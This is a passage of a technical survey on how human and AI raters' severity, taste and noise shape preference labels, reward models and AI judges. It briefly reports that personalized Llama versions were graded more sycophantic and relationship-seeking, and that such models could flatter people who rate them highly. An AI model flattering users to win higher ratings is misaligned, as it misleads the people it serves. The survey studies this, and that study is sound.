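As with raters' own scores, the offset cancels when two responses are compared, and a positive slope keeps the sign of the difference, so the response with the higher reward still ranks higher. In Raj's test, accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with PEBS. One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, which would reverse the order for that person, but this did not affect the result.

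The slope can still make a prediction more or less confident. The Bradley–Terry loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, fell by 5.7% on average, although the median change was close to zero. The improvement must come from the slopes, because offsets cancel in this loss too. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of people with unusual offsets.

Raj also relabeled preference pairs using the corrected rewards and retrained two language models on them, raising their accuracy on pairs by 9 and 13 percentage points. If each pair came from one person, the correction could not have changed its label. The gain may instead come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's predictions.

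On MultiPref, whose labels compare two responses on a five-step scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%. A small gain would be expected if most of the benefit comes from severity. But Raj's formula had predicted a gain of 18%, and the paper attributes the shortfall to labels that don't follow a normal distribution.

PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of the people in PRISM, apparently compared with fitting one line for everyone. They are most likely people who are close to the average but whose few scores happened to be high or low. For someone who truly scores 20 points above the average, correcting by 11 points still improves the predictions but leaves them 9 points too low. Shrinkage is strongest for people who gave few scores. If many of them belong to underrepresented groups, it moves those groups' estimates toward the majority's, so Raj recommends checking the results for minority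 raters separately.

### Taste as a weighted sum of shared features

Two people with different tastes can rank the same responses in opposite orders, which no choice of offset and positive slope can reproduce. Barreto and colleagues therefore give each response several numbers, called reward features, and give each rater a weight for each feature. Rater $h$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

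$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{hk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the value of feature $k$ and $w_{hk}$ is the rater's weight for it.

Suppose there are two features, detail and friendliness. The first response has values of 3 and 1, and the second has values of 1 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 gives the responses rewards of 1.7 and 0.9, so picks the first about 69% of the time. Another rater, with weights of −0.2 and 0.6 on the same features, gives them rewards of 0 and 1, so picks the second about 73% of the time.

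Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together until they predict the labels well, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. A learned feature may not match a quality that is easy to name, such as friendliness. Estimating a new rater's weights with the features fixed is an ordinary logistic regression and needs few labels.

How much this can help depends on whether raters differ in taste or merely choose inconsistently. Let $z_h$ be the probability that person $h$ prefers the first response. A developer who shows everyone the same response can satisfy at most

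$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[z_h],\ 1-\mathbb{E}[z_h]\big)$$

of people, while one who knows each person's probability can satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_h,\ 1-z_h)\big]$$

In the necklace example, the long answer gets 60% of the choices, so always predicting it is right 60% of the time. Knowing who is choosing raises that accuracy to 100% if people have firm but different tastes, but doesn't change it if they all have the same weak preference.

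Barreto and colleagues also prove how closely performance on the training data matches performance on the whole population of users. Suppose $m$ raters give $n$ labels each, and let $\ell$ be the prediction loss on a label, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the training data differs from the expected loss for the population by at most

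$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}(\ell \mid H)\big] + \mathbb{V}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H]\big)\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{V}(\ell \mid H)]$ measures how much the loss varies between labels from the same rater, and $\mathbb{V}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])$ measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more labels per rater reduces only the first term, and reducing the second requires more raters, as in the simple calculation for length.

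Suppose the two variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 40 raters who give 100 labels each, the bound is 0.084, and it would still round to 0.084 with unlimited labels from the same 40 people. With 4,000 raters who give one label each, the bound is 0.010.

This bound applies to a model fixed in advance. For a model chosen by training, Barreto and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the model's flexibility. A model that can treat every rater differently is more flexible, so it generally needs more data, and that extra data brings no benefit if the raters all agree.

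The experiments used artificial raters, who labeled about 61,000 pairs of responses. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as the length of a response or its number of adverbs, and always chose the response with the higher total score. Given ten labels from each of 500 new artificial raters, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Two large language models from 2024, given the same labels in their prompts, did no better than chance.

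The team also refitted only the last layer of a reward model trained on pooled labels for each new rater. The refitted models did no better than the original, which suggests that training without rater identities had not produced the features needed to tell raters apart. A developer may therefore be unable to recover individual tastes later by adding a few labels from each person.

The artificial raters suit the method unusually well, because they make no random errors and their preferences really are weighted sums. In another experiment, 8 to 10 publicly available reward models served as the raters, and the team kept only pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. After adapting to 50 labels, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model reflects the average taste of many people, so neither experiment shows how well the method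 captures one person's taste.

### Mixtures of typical raters

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater as a mixture of a few typical raters, called prototypes. The weights in the mixture are nonnegative and add up to 1, so a rater might be 70% like one prototype and 30% like another. In one version of the model, each prototype has an ideal response, and a rater's reward for a response is lower the farther the response is from that rater's weighted mixture of the ideals.

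Suppose only length matters, and the two prototypes prefer 100 and 400 words. A rater with equal weights likes 250 words best. No mixture of the two can represent someone who wants 600 words, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Barreto's model doesn't restrict its weights this way, but a PAL model has less to learn about each person. For a simple version of PAL and a large enough pool of raters, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per person grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the many dimensions of the text representation.

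Their best-known result comes from summaries of Reddit posts. PAL's accuracy for new raters is based on ten labels from each.

| Method | Accuracy for raters in the training data | Accuracy for new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on pooled labels | 59% | 55% |
| P-DPO, an earlier personalized method | 91% | 55% |
| PAL | 93% | 92% |

The preferences in this data set are artificial. A majority group always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so a few labels are enough to identify a rater's group. P-DPO treats all new raters alike, so the large gap in the last column mostly reflects the value of having ten labels rather than none.

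PAL correctly predicted 70.5% of real choices between AI-generated images, compared with 68.0% for an earlier model. But PAL beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, which treats all raters alike. Chen and colleagues suspect that such data sets contain little variety in taste, because strict instructions make raters apply the same criteria and a few people supply much of the data.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the reward model. The model reads some of a person's earlier choices and describes what the person seems to want in the current situation. It then turns that description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. The description can change with the prompt, so for the same person the model can score short answers higher on one kind of question and long answers higher on another.

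The tests compared this method with PAL and with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's labels. They used choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI responses, filtered to favor cases where personal taste matters. All the models in this table have about 8 billion parameters.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward model | 63.3% | 67.2% |
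| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 scorings | 68.1% | 75.9% |

The pooled model used no information about individual raters, yet it predicted their choices much better than PAL did. Two other personalized models also did worse than the pooled one. Estimating a person's taste adds error, and with real raters this error can outweigh the benefit. P-GenRM beat the pooled model, but only by about two percentage points on PRISM. It was also trained on worked examples written by OpenAI's o3, a more capable model, so some of its advantage may come from better reasoning about responses in general.

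The last row of the table averages 16 scorings based on the person's own history and 8 based on the histories of similar users. The similar users' histories added little accuracy. Averaging 32 scorings from the person's own history gave 67.7% on PRISM, which is within the margin of error of the last row's 68.1%. Using only similar users' histories gave 57.7%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging out randomness in the language model's scoring.

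### What the models need

All these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person. An anonymous code for each rater is enough, as long as it stays the same across items. Raj could not model individual annotators in HelpSteer2 because the data set doesn't identify them, and instead used its five quality scales as stand-ins for raters.

| Method | What it estimates | Do raters need to judge the same items? | Labels from each person |
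|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch model | Severity and scale use | Yes, enough to link all the raters | Several scores, ideally with 3 to 5 raters per item |
| PEBS | Offset and slope | Not for predicting a person's scores | At least 5 scores |
| Reward features | Taste | No | 10 to 50 choices in tests with artificial raters |
| PAL | Taste | No | 10 to 20 choices in a test with artificial preferences |
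| P-GenRM | Taste | No | A history of choices |

The numbers for taste are probably optimistic for real people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied how many annotations it takes to recognize an annotator. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each answer. A classifier that used the labels and explanations, with the content of the sentences largely removed, identified the annotator from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average of 50 annotations, it was right 96.4% of the time. A preference label without an explanation contains less information, so recognizing a rater's personal patterns may take even more labels.

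These models don't need repeated judgments, but a developer needs those judgments to tell how good the predictions are. If a model correctly predicts 68% of a person's choices, the other 32% may be noise that no model could predict or tastes that this model missed.

### Removing, reweighting or returning a rater's part

Once a developer has estimated each rater's part of the labels, it makes sense to remove severity to compare responses that different people scored, provided the strict raters have not simply noticed more faults. Removing taste is harder to define, because choosing between two equally accurate answers requires some taste. In practice, the developer averages the raters' weights and so adopts the average taste of the pool.

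The developer can also change how much each rater counts. Suppose 30 of 40 raters have a weight of 0.5 for length, and the other 10 have a weight of −0.7. The plain average is 0.2, so the model learns to write longer answers. If the two kinds of people are equally common among users, the developer can count the two groups equally, which makes the average −0.1 and teaches the model to write slightly shorter answers. This corrects the mismatch between raters and users, but someone has to decide how much each group's taste should count.

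The remaining option is to give each person a model that follows their own taste. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the language model Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on all the PRISM preferences, and the fourth on the same preferences with a small set of learned numbers for each person.

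| Version | Chosen as best after one response | Rating compared with the unmodified version (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on pooled preferences produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personalization added 1.5 points. After longer conversations, participants' rankings of the pooled and personalized versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The version with a description in its prompt did badly largely because it gave shorter answers.

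The gain may be small for reasons other than people having similar tastes. The pooled model could already learn that different questions call for different kinds of answer, which accounts for some of what looks like personal taste. A better method might also produce a larger gain from the same labels. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their views.

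Noise also limits what personalization can achieve. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate and rank the four versions at the end of each conversation. The highest-rated version also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though participants gave both judgments in the same sitting.

On ten-point scales, a language model graded both trained versions higher than the other two, by 0.5 points for sycophancy and 0.6 points for relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as companions). Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A model that follows each person's ratings more closely could therefore give the most flattery to people who rate it highly.

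## Labels given by an AI model

Developers can also get preference labels from a language model, usually called an AI judge. The judge receives a prompt, two responses and instructions, and picks the better response. Training on these choices is called AI feedback and works exactly as it does with human choices. Developers often ask several judges and keep only the pairs on which enough of them agree (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*).

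Some methods don't require choosing between two responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaces preference labels with checklists. An AI judge marks a response against the checklist, and the result is the reward. Models trained this way did much better than models trained on a judge's overall scores.

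### How much AI feedback laboratories use

Anthropic's documents show that AI models supply some of the material used to train Claude, but not how much. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, and says that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all went through "substantial post-training" aimed at the constitution's values, and that their training data includes synthetic data from other models. Anthropic also mentions an automated system that graded Claude's work in some training exercises. It gives no figures for how many preference labels came from people and how many from models.

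People still do some of the labeling, including the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, published in 2025. But outsiders cannot work out the proportions of human and AI labels used for the leading models.

### One judge is one rater

If a single judge labels every pair, its severity cancels in each choice, as a person's does. Its personal component does not cancel, and the data cannot separate it from the shared component without a second rater. A reward model trained on a million of this judge's labels would learn the judge's taste very precisely and score it as quality. Although quirks that follow no pattern can cancel across many pairs, a consistent preference for long answers would remain.

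In the earlier calculation for length, the standard error of the learned weight was 0.079 with 40 people and would be 0.5 with one randomly chosen person. An AI judge may do better than that one person, because it has learned from many people's writing and its preferences may be close to the average. If its weight for length is within about 0.08 of the population's, it does as well as the 40 people, but this can't be checked from the judge's labels alone.

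*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured all the parts of the additive model in a crossed design, in which twelve AI judges each scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times. The last column converts the results into a choice between two essays on the same topic.

| Part | Share of a score | Share of a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Essay (shared component) | 56.7% | 72% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% | 0% |
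| Judge-by-essay (personal component) | 14.3% | 18% |
| Noise between repeats | 7.8% | 10% |
| Topic and judge-by-topic | 4.5% | 0% |

Under the assumptions used earlier for people, two of these judges would choose the same essay about 76% of the time, and one judge would repeat its own choice about 86% of the time. Student essays probably differ more in quality than two AI answers to the same prompt do. If the essays differed half as much and nothing else changed, the shared and personal parts would each be about 39%.

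Two AI judges' scores correlate at about 0.72, but each judge's scores correlate with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Errors in the human scores explain some of this gap. The rest may come from a tendency that AI judges share but people do not, which appraisal researchers would call a source effect.

Judges agree much more about language models overall than about individual responses. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score 32 language models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at 0.72. Agreement was lowest on the best responses.

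Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that rankings of systems can still have a limit. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system-by-judge}}}$$

Adding questions does not reduce a judge's general preference for one system's answers. For scores on the MT-Bench questions, the limit was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current models among them. When the judges compared responses directly, the limit rose to 0.986, so individual preferences had little effect on which existing system won. This is reassuring for benchmarks but less so for training, because training pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, including habits that no existing system shows.

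### Asking the same judge again

Running a judge several times reduces the random noise in its labels but not the effect of its own taste. In the essay study, unlimited repeats by one judge would raise the reliability of a comparison from 0.72 to 0.80, while two different judges answering once each would raise it to 0.84.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the noise in two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two responses to each of 29 questions 50 times and also scored every response 50 times. Yagubyan reports that 44.7% of the variance in scores lay within questions and calls this noise. That figure probably also includes differences between the judges or between the two responses, because the separate results imply 42% noise for one judge and 23% for the other, and a pooled figure should fall between them. The responses were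 deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real difference to detect.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices differed from the one it made most often on the same question. Most of these came from 15 harder questions, where the rate was 23.6%, compared with 2.9% for the other 14. Two random runs would therefore agree roughly 80% of the time. When Yagubyan set the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero, the two judges' rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

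A majority vote over 11 runs matched the judge's 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But the two judges' 50-run verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in 5 of 20 cases, though with 20 runs per case, some of these reversals may be due to chance.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) calculated how much information repeated judgments add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for 52,500 judgments in total.

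The Kish design effect, used earlier for raters who share working conditions, also applies to one judge's repeats. If any two errors on the same item correlate at $\rho$, the average of $N$ ratings has $1 + (N-1)\rho$ times the error variance it would have with independent errors. The effective number of ratings is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million repeats are worth no more than two independent ratings. On the 150 items with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These are the results for three of the models with the standard instructions:

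| Judge | Correlation | 3 ratings | 10 ratings | 20 ratings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A judge that always repeats itself has a correlation of 1, so its ten ratings count as one. A low number therefore doesn't mean that a judge is erratic. The figures come from a task with right answers and may differ for preferences, but the formula applies to any judge whose mistakes or tastes recur.

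### Whether panels of different models help

The same formula works for a panel if $\rho$ is the average correlation between different judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, and Hossain and colleagues tested several other panels. All the results in this table come from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with reference labels for the better response, but the two studies used different versions.

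| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

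Choosing judges from different companies helped little. In Hossain's data, errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds produced the most independent panel. But the three strong models alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel. The best single judge in Kohli's panel, at 95.5%, also beat the panel as a whole, although a developer needs reference labels to know which judge is best.

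Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of the high correlation between strong judges. Suppose 3% of those labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 5% of the pairs. Judges who correctly judge a mislabeled pair would all be marked wrong, so the judges' measured errors would correlate at about 0.33. For judges who are right only 63% of the time, the same mislabeling would produce a correlation below 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed their results, but they ran this check on the weaker judges.

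Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three language-inference tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. The comparison favors people in two ways. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers, which removes any one person's recurring habits. Kohli also used the majority of those same pooled answers to define the correct label.

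These studies mostly used questions with a correct answer. On matters of taste, AI judges seem to differ more, so a panel has more disagreement to average out. In the crossed study by Li and colleagues, six AI judges scored material from the same benchmarks as the 12 students. The reliability of one AI judge, calculated from the panel's, was 0.22 for the quality of AI answers and 0.18 for summaries, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 for one student. For the similarity of two sentences, one AI judge was slightly more reliable than one student, at 0.84 against 0.79. Differences in severity between raters lower all these figures.

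Models also have stable preferences of their own. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started on the chosen one. The models' rankings of ten types of question typically correlated at 0.79, but their rankings of nine industries correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost nothing in common on the industries. This is only indirect evidence about judging, because the models were choosing what to do rather than which response was better. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other, particularly about cultural sensitivity.

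A panel can average out such differences, but not a preference that all its members learned from similar training data.

### What is easier to measure in an AI judge

No study has yet separated shared taste, personal taste and noise in people's preference labels, but Sunkavalli did the equivalent for AI judges with 35,172 essay scores. Researchers can have every AI judge score every response as often as they like, because a model doesn't tire and has no access to its last answer unless the developer supplies it.

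Repeating a request measures a judge's consistency only if the judge generates a new answer each time. Anand found at first that 99.8% of repeated requests returned an identical stored answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Noise also depends on the temperature setting, which caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats in the essay study, depending on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that a consistent judge may still have a strong position bias. Anand ran every comparison in both orders and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Averaging the two orders cancels this advantage.

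Developers can also change a judge's written criteria and measure the effect. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. But more agreement does not always mean better judgment. Song and colleagues found that giving judges only the same rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the shared format.

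An AI judge's labels can also change when its provider updates the model. Essay scores fell by 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would usually have revealed four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. A change in severity alone would not affect choices between responses, but a new version may also favor different qualities, so a developer who collects choices would need to recheck a fixed set of pairs.

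As with job ratings, whether a judge's taste counts as error depends on the purpose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that if an analyst cares about only one judge, that judge's interaction with the responses counts as signal instead of error. Reliability then rises even though no label has changed. Treating the interaction as signal makes sense if the developer wants that particular judge's reading of a set of rules, but not if the judge stands in for users.

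For that purpose, the developer needs an outside reference. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct answer for 10% of their items. In the settings where judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, this cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points, although the way they chose the revealed items makes the improvement look larger than it should. Revealing the answers did not improve the classification of individual items. For preferences, the trusted labels would have to come from enough people to average out their individual tastes.

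## Which values reach the trained model

A rater's preference can reach a model only if the developer hires that rater, shows them responses that differ in the relevant way, and keeps the label. Training then combines the label with other raters' labels and with values from written rules and the text the model first learned from. Any of these steps can weaken a preference, but the last stage of training can also make it much stronger than it was in any rater.

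### The raters behind early models

The best-documented raters worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT and the assistant that preceded Anthropic's Claude, two projects whose methods were published in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects what the two companies published about these raters.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's early assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, later also Upwork |
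| Location | 53% in Southeast Asia, 17% in the US | All in the US |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Degree | About 90% | Over 70% |
| Selection | Agreement with the researchers | Most active workers, with no filter for agreement |
| Meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" | Detailed guidelines | Mostly left to the raters |

OpenAI favored raters who already agreed with its researchers. Coyne reports that it used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, and that the researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Selecting raters this way removes some personal taste before labeling begins and moves the shared component toward the researchers' views. Anthropic did less of this selection, which may partly explain the lower agreement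 in its data (63%, compared with OpenAI's 73%).

Instructions changed the labels too. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer a response in one task and reject it in the other.

The developers also decided how much each label counted. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Meta asked the raters for its Llama 2 model to choose among four degrees of preference, and trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the preference was stronger. A rater who often calls a response "significantly better" then has more influence on the model than someone with the same tastes who usually says "slightly better", a difference that wouldn't matter if raters only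 picked the better response.

### What developers disclose now

Companies have published much less about the raters of later models. Chalkidis examined documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave no further details about raters for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that several data-work platforms hire and manage its workers, whose tasks include choosing the better response. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity in some of its data collection, but did not specify whether this applied to preference labels.

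Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. It described the reading and writing tests that annotators had to pass, but not how many people it hired or who they were. For Llama 3, it wrote that most of its training data came from models. Chalkidis found no information about the people who labeled data for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 questions, identifies training data as one of the areas where they disclose least. Its questions cover the main sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections, but not how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves. Even if a company answered every question in full, outsiders couldn't estimate how much of its labels reflects individual raters.

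Such gaps have causes other than commercial secrecy. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that, among research papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025, only 18.7% reported how annotators were trained, 24.0% reported annotators' language proficiency, and 34.1% released their annotation guidelines.

### Finding the preferences in a data set

Researchers can study what the labels reward even without information about the raters. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method for finding differences between responses that predict which one people chose. Researchers don't have to guess in advance what those differences are.

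The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using an average of four out of 32 learned features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions do not fit reliably.

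The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

$z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first response has, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including the word count keeps a general preference for long answers from appearing as a preference for a feature common in long answers. The researchers convert the weight $\beta_j$ into the average change in how often a response wins.

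Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. In the five they examined most closely, predictions based on the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It was only 30% for HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released from its early assistant project, so the method misses most of what a reward model can learn from that data set. The method also finds only correlations, so raters may be reacting to something that accompanies a feature rather than to the feature itself.

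Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, which allowed an independent check. The explanation matched at least one feature active for that pair in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that raters express from those that a data set can measure. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, a rater's taste for informality can't affect the labels. Two of the data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. A rater who cares about the environment would have had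 many more chances to express that preference in Community Alignment.

### Data sets that reward opposite behavior

These are some of the effects Movva and colleagues found. Each is the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature, controlling for length.

| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
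| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual role-play or descriptions | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't express a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

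Anthropic's raters preferred responses that refused unethical requests, while refusing was the most heavily penalized feature on LMArena. Preferences also conflict over flippant jokes, which help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. Developers often train on several of these data sets together, and Movva and colleagues warn that the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

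The conflict over refusals may reflect the two groups' different situations rather than different values. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and identify the more harmful one. LMArena's visitors bring their own requests, and a refusal doesn't give them what they asked for. The same person could plausibly rate refusals differently in the two settings.

The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn a value that raters don't hold. About three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves at the political center or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying secondhand to help the environment. The annotator probably rejected it for missing the point. But if such pairs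 are common, a reward model may learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment.

### Reversing the labels on refusals

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the LMArena pairs in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request and the other complied, then switched the winner and loser. A small reward model trained on the original data chose the right response on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the data with 1,000 pairs switched raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other kinds of question.

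The LMArena releases contained roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels probably had a large effect. However, the improved reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

Switching the labels also replaces the voters' actual preferences with the developer's, rather than correcting errors in the record. Several of the published examples are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction, not dangerous instructions, and developers may reasonably set different limits on such content. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's public ratings with the switched labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

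### How pooling and training change a preference

Community Alignment includes an ID for each annotator, which let Movva and colleagues estimate how much annotators differ. For each feature $j$, they gave each annotator $a$ a weight $\beta_{j,a}$ and assumed that these weights are normally distributed with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. The features are on a common scale, so the weights are comparable.

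Annotators differed most over formatting. The average weight for paragraphs instead of bulleted lists was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. The average weight for sustainability was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies that about 10% of annotators liked it.

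A rater with a weight of +0.47, two standard deviations above the average, strongly prefers paragraphs. Replacing an average rater with this one in a pool of 40 equally active raters moves the pool's weight only from −0.37 to −0.35, so pooling removes almost all of the preference.

Training can then exaggerate what remains. Suppose two responses differ by one standard deviation on this feature and are otherwise alike. With a weight of −0.37, raters choose the list 59% of the time. In the idealized calculation used earlier, training with a drift penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of producing the list by $e^{0.37/\lambda}$. If the original model was equally likely to produce either response, the results are:

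| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of lists from the trained model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the model produces lists as often as raters choose them, but with a penalty of 0.1 it produces lists almost every time, even if raters only mildly prefer them on average. People who prefer paragraphs then hardly ever get them. Real training doesn't match this calculation exactly, but how strongly a model acts on a preference depends on the penalty as well as the labels.

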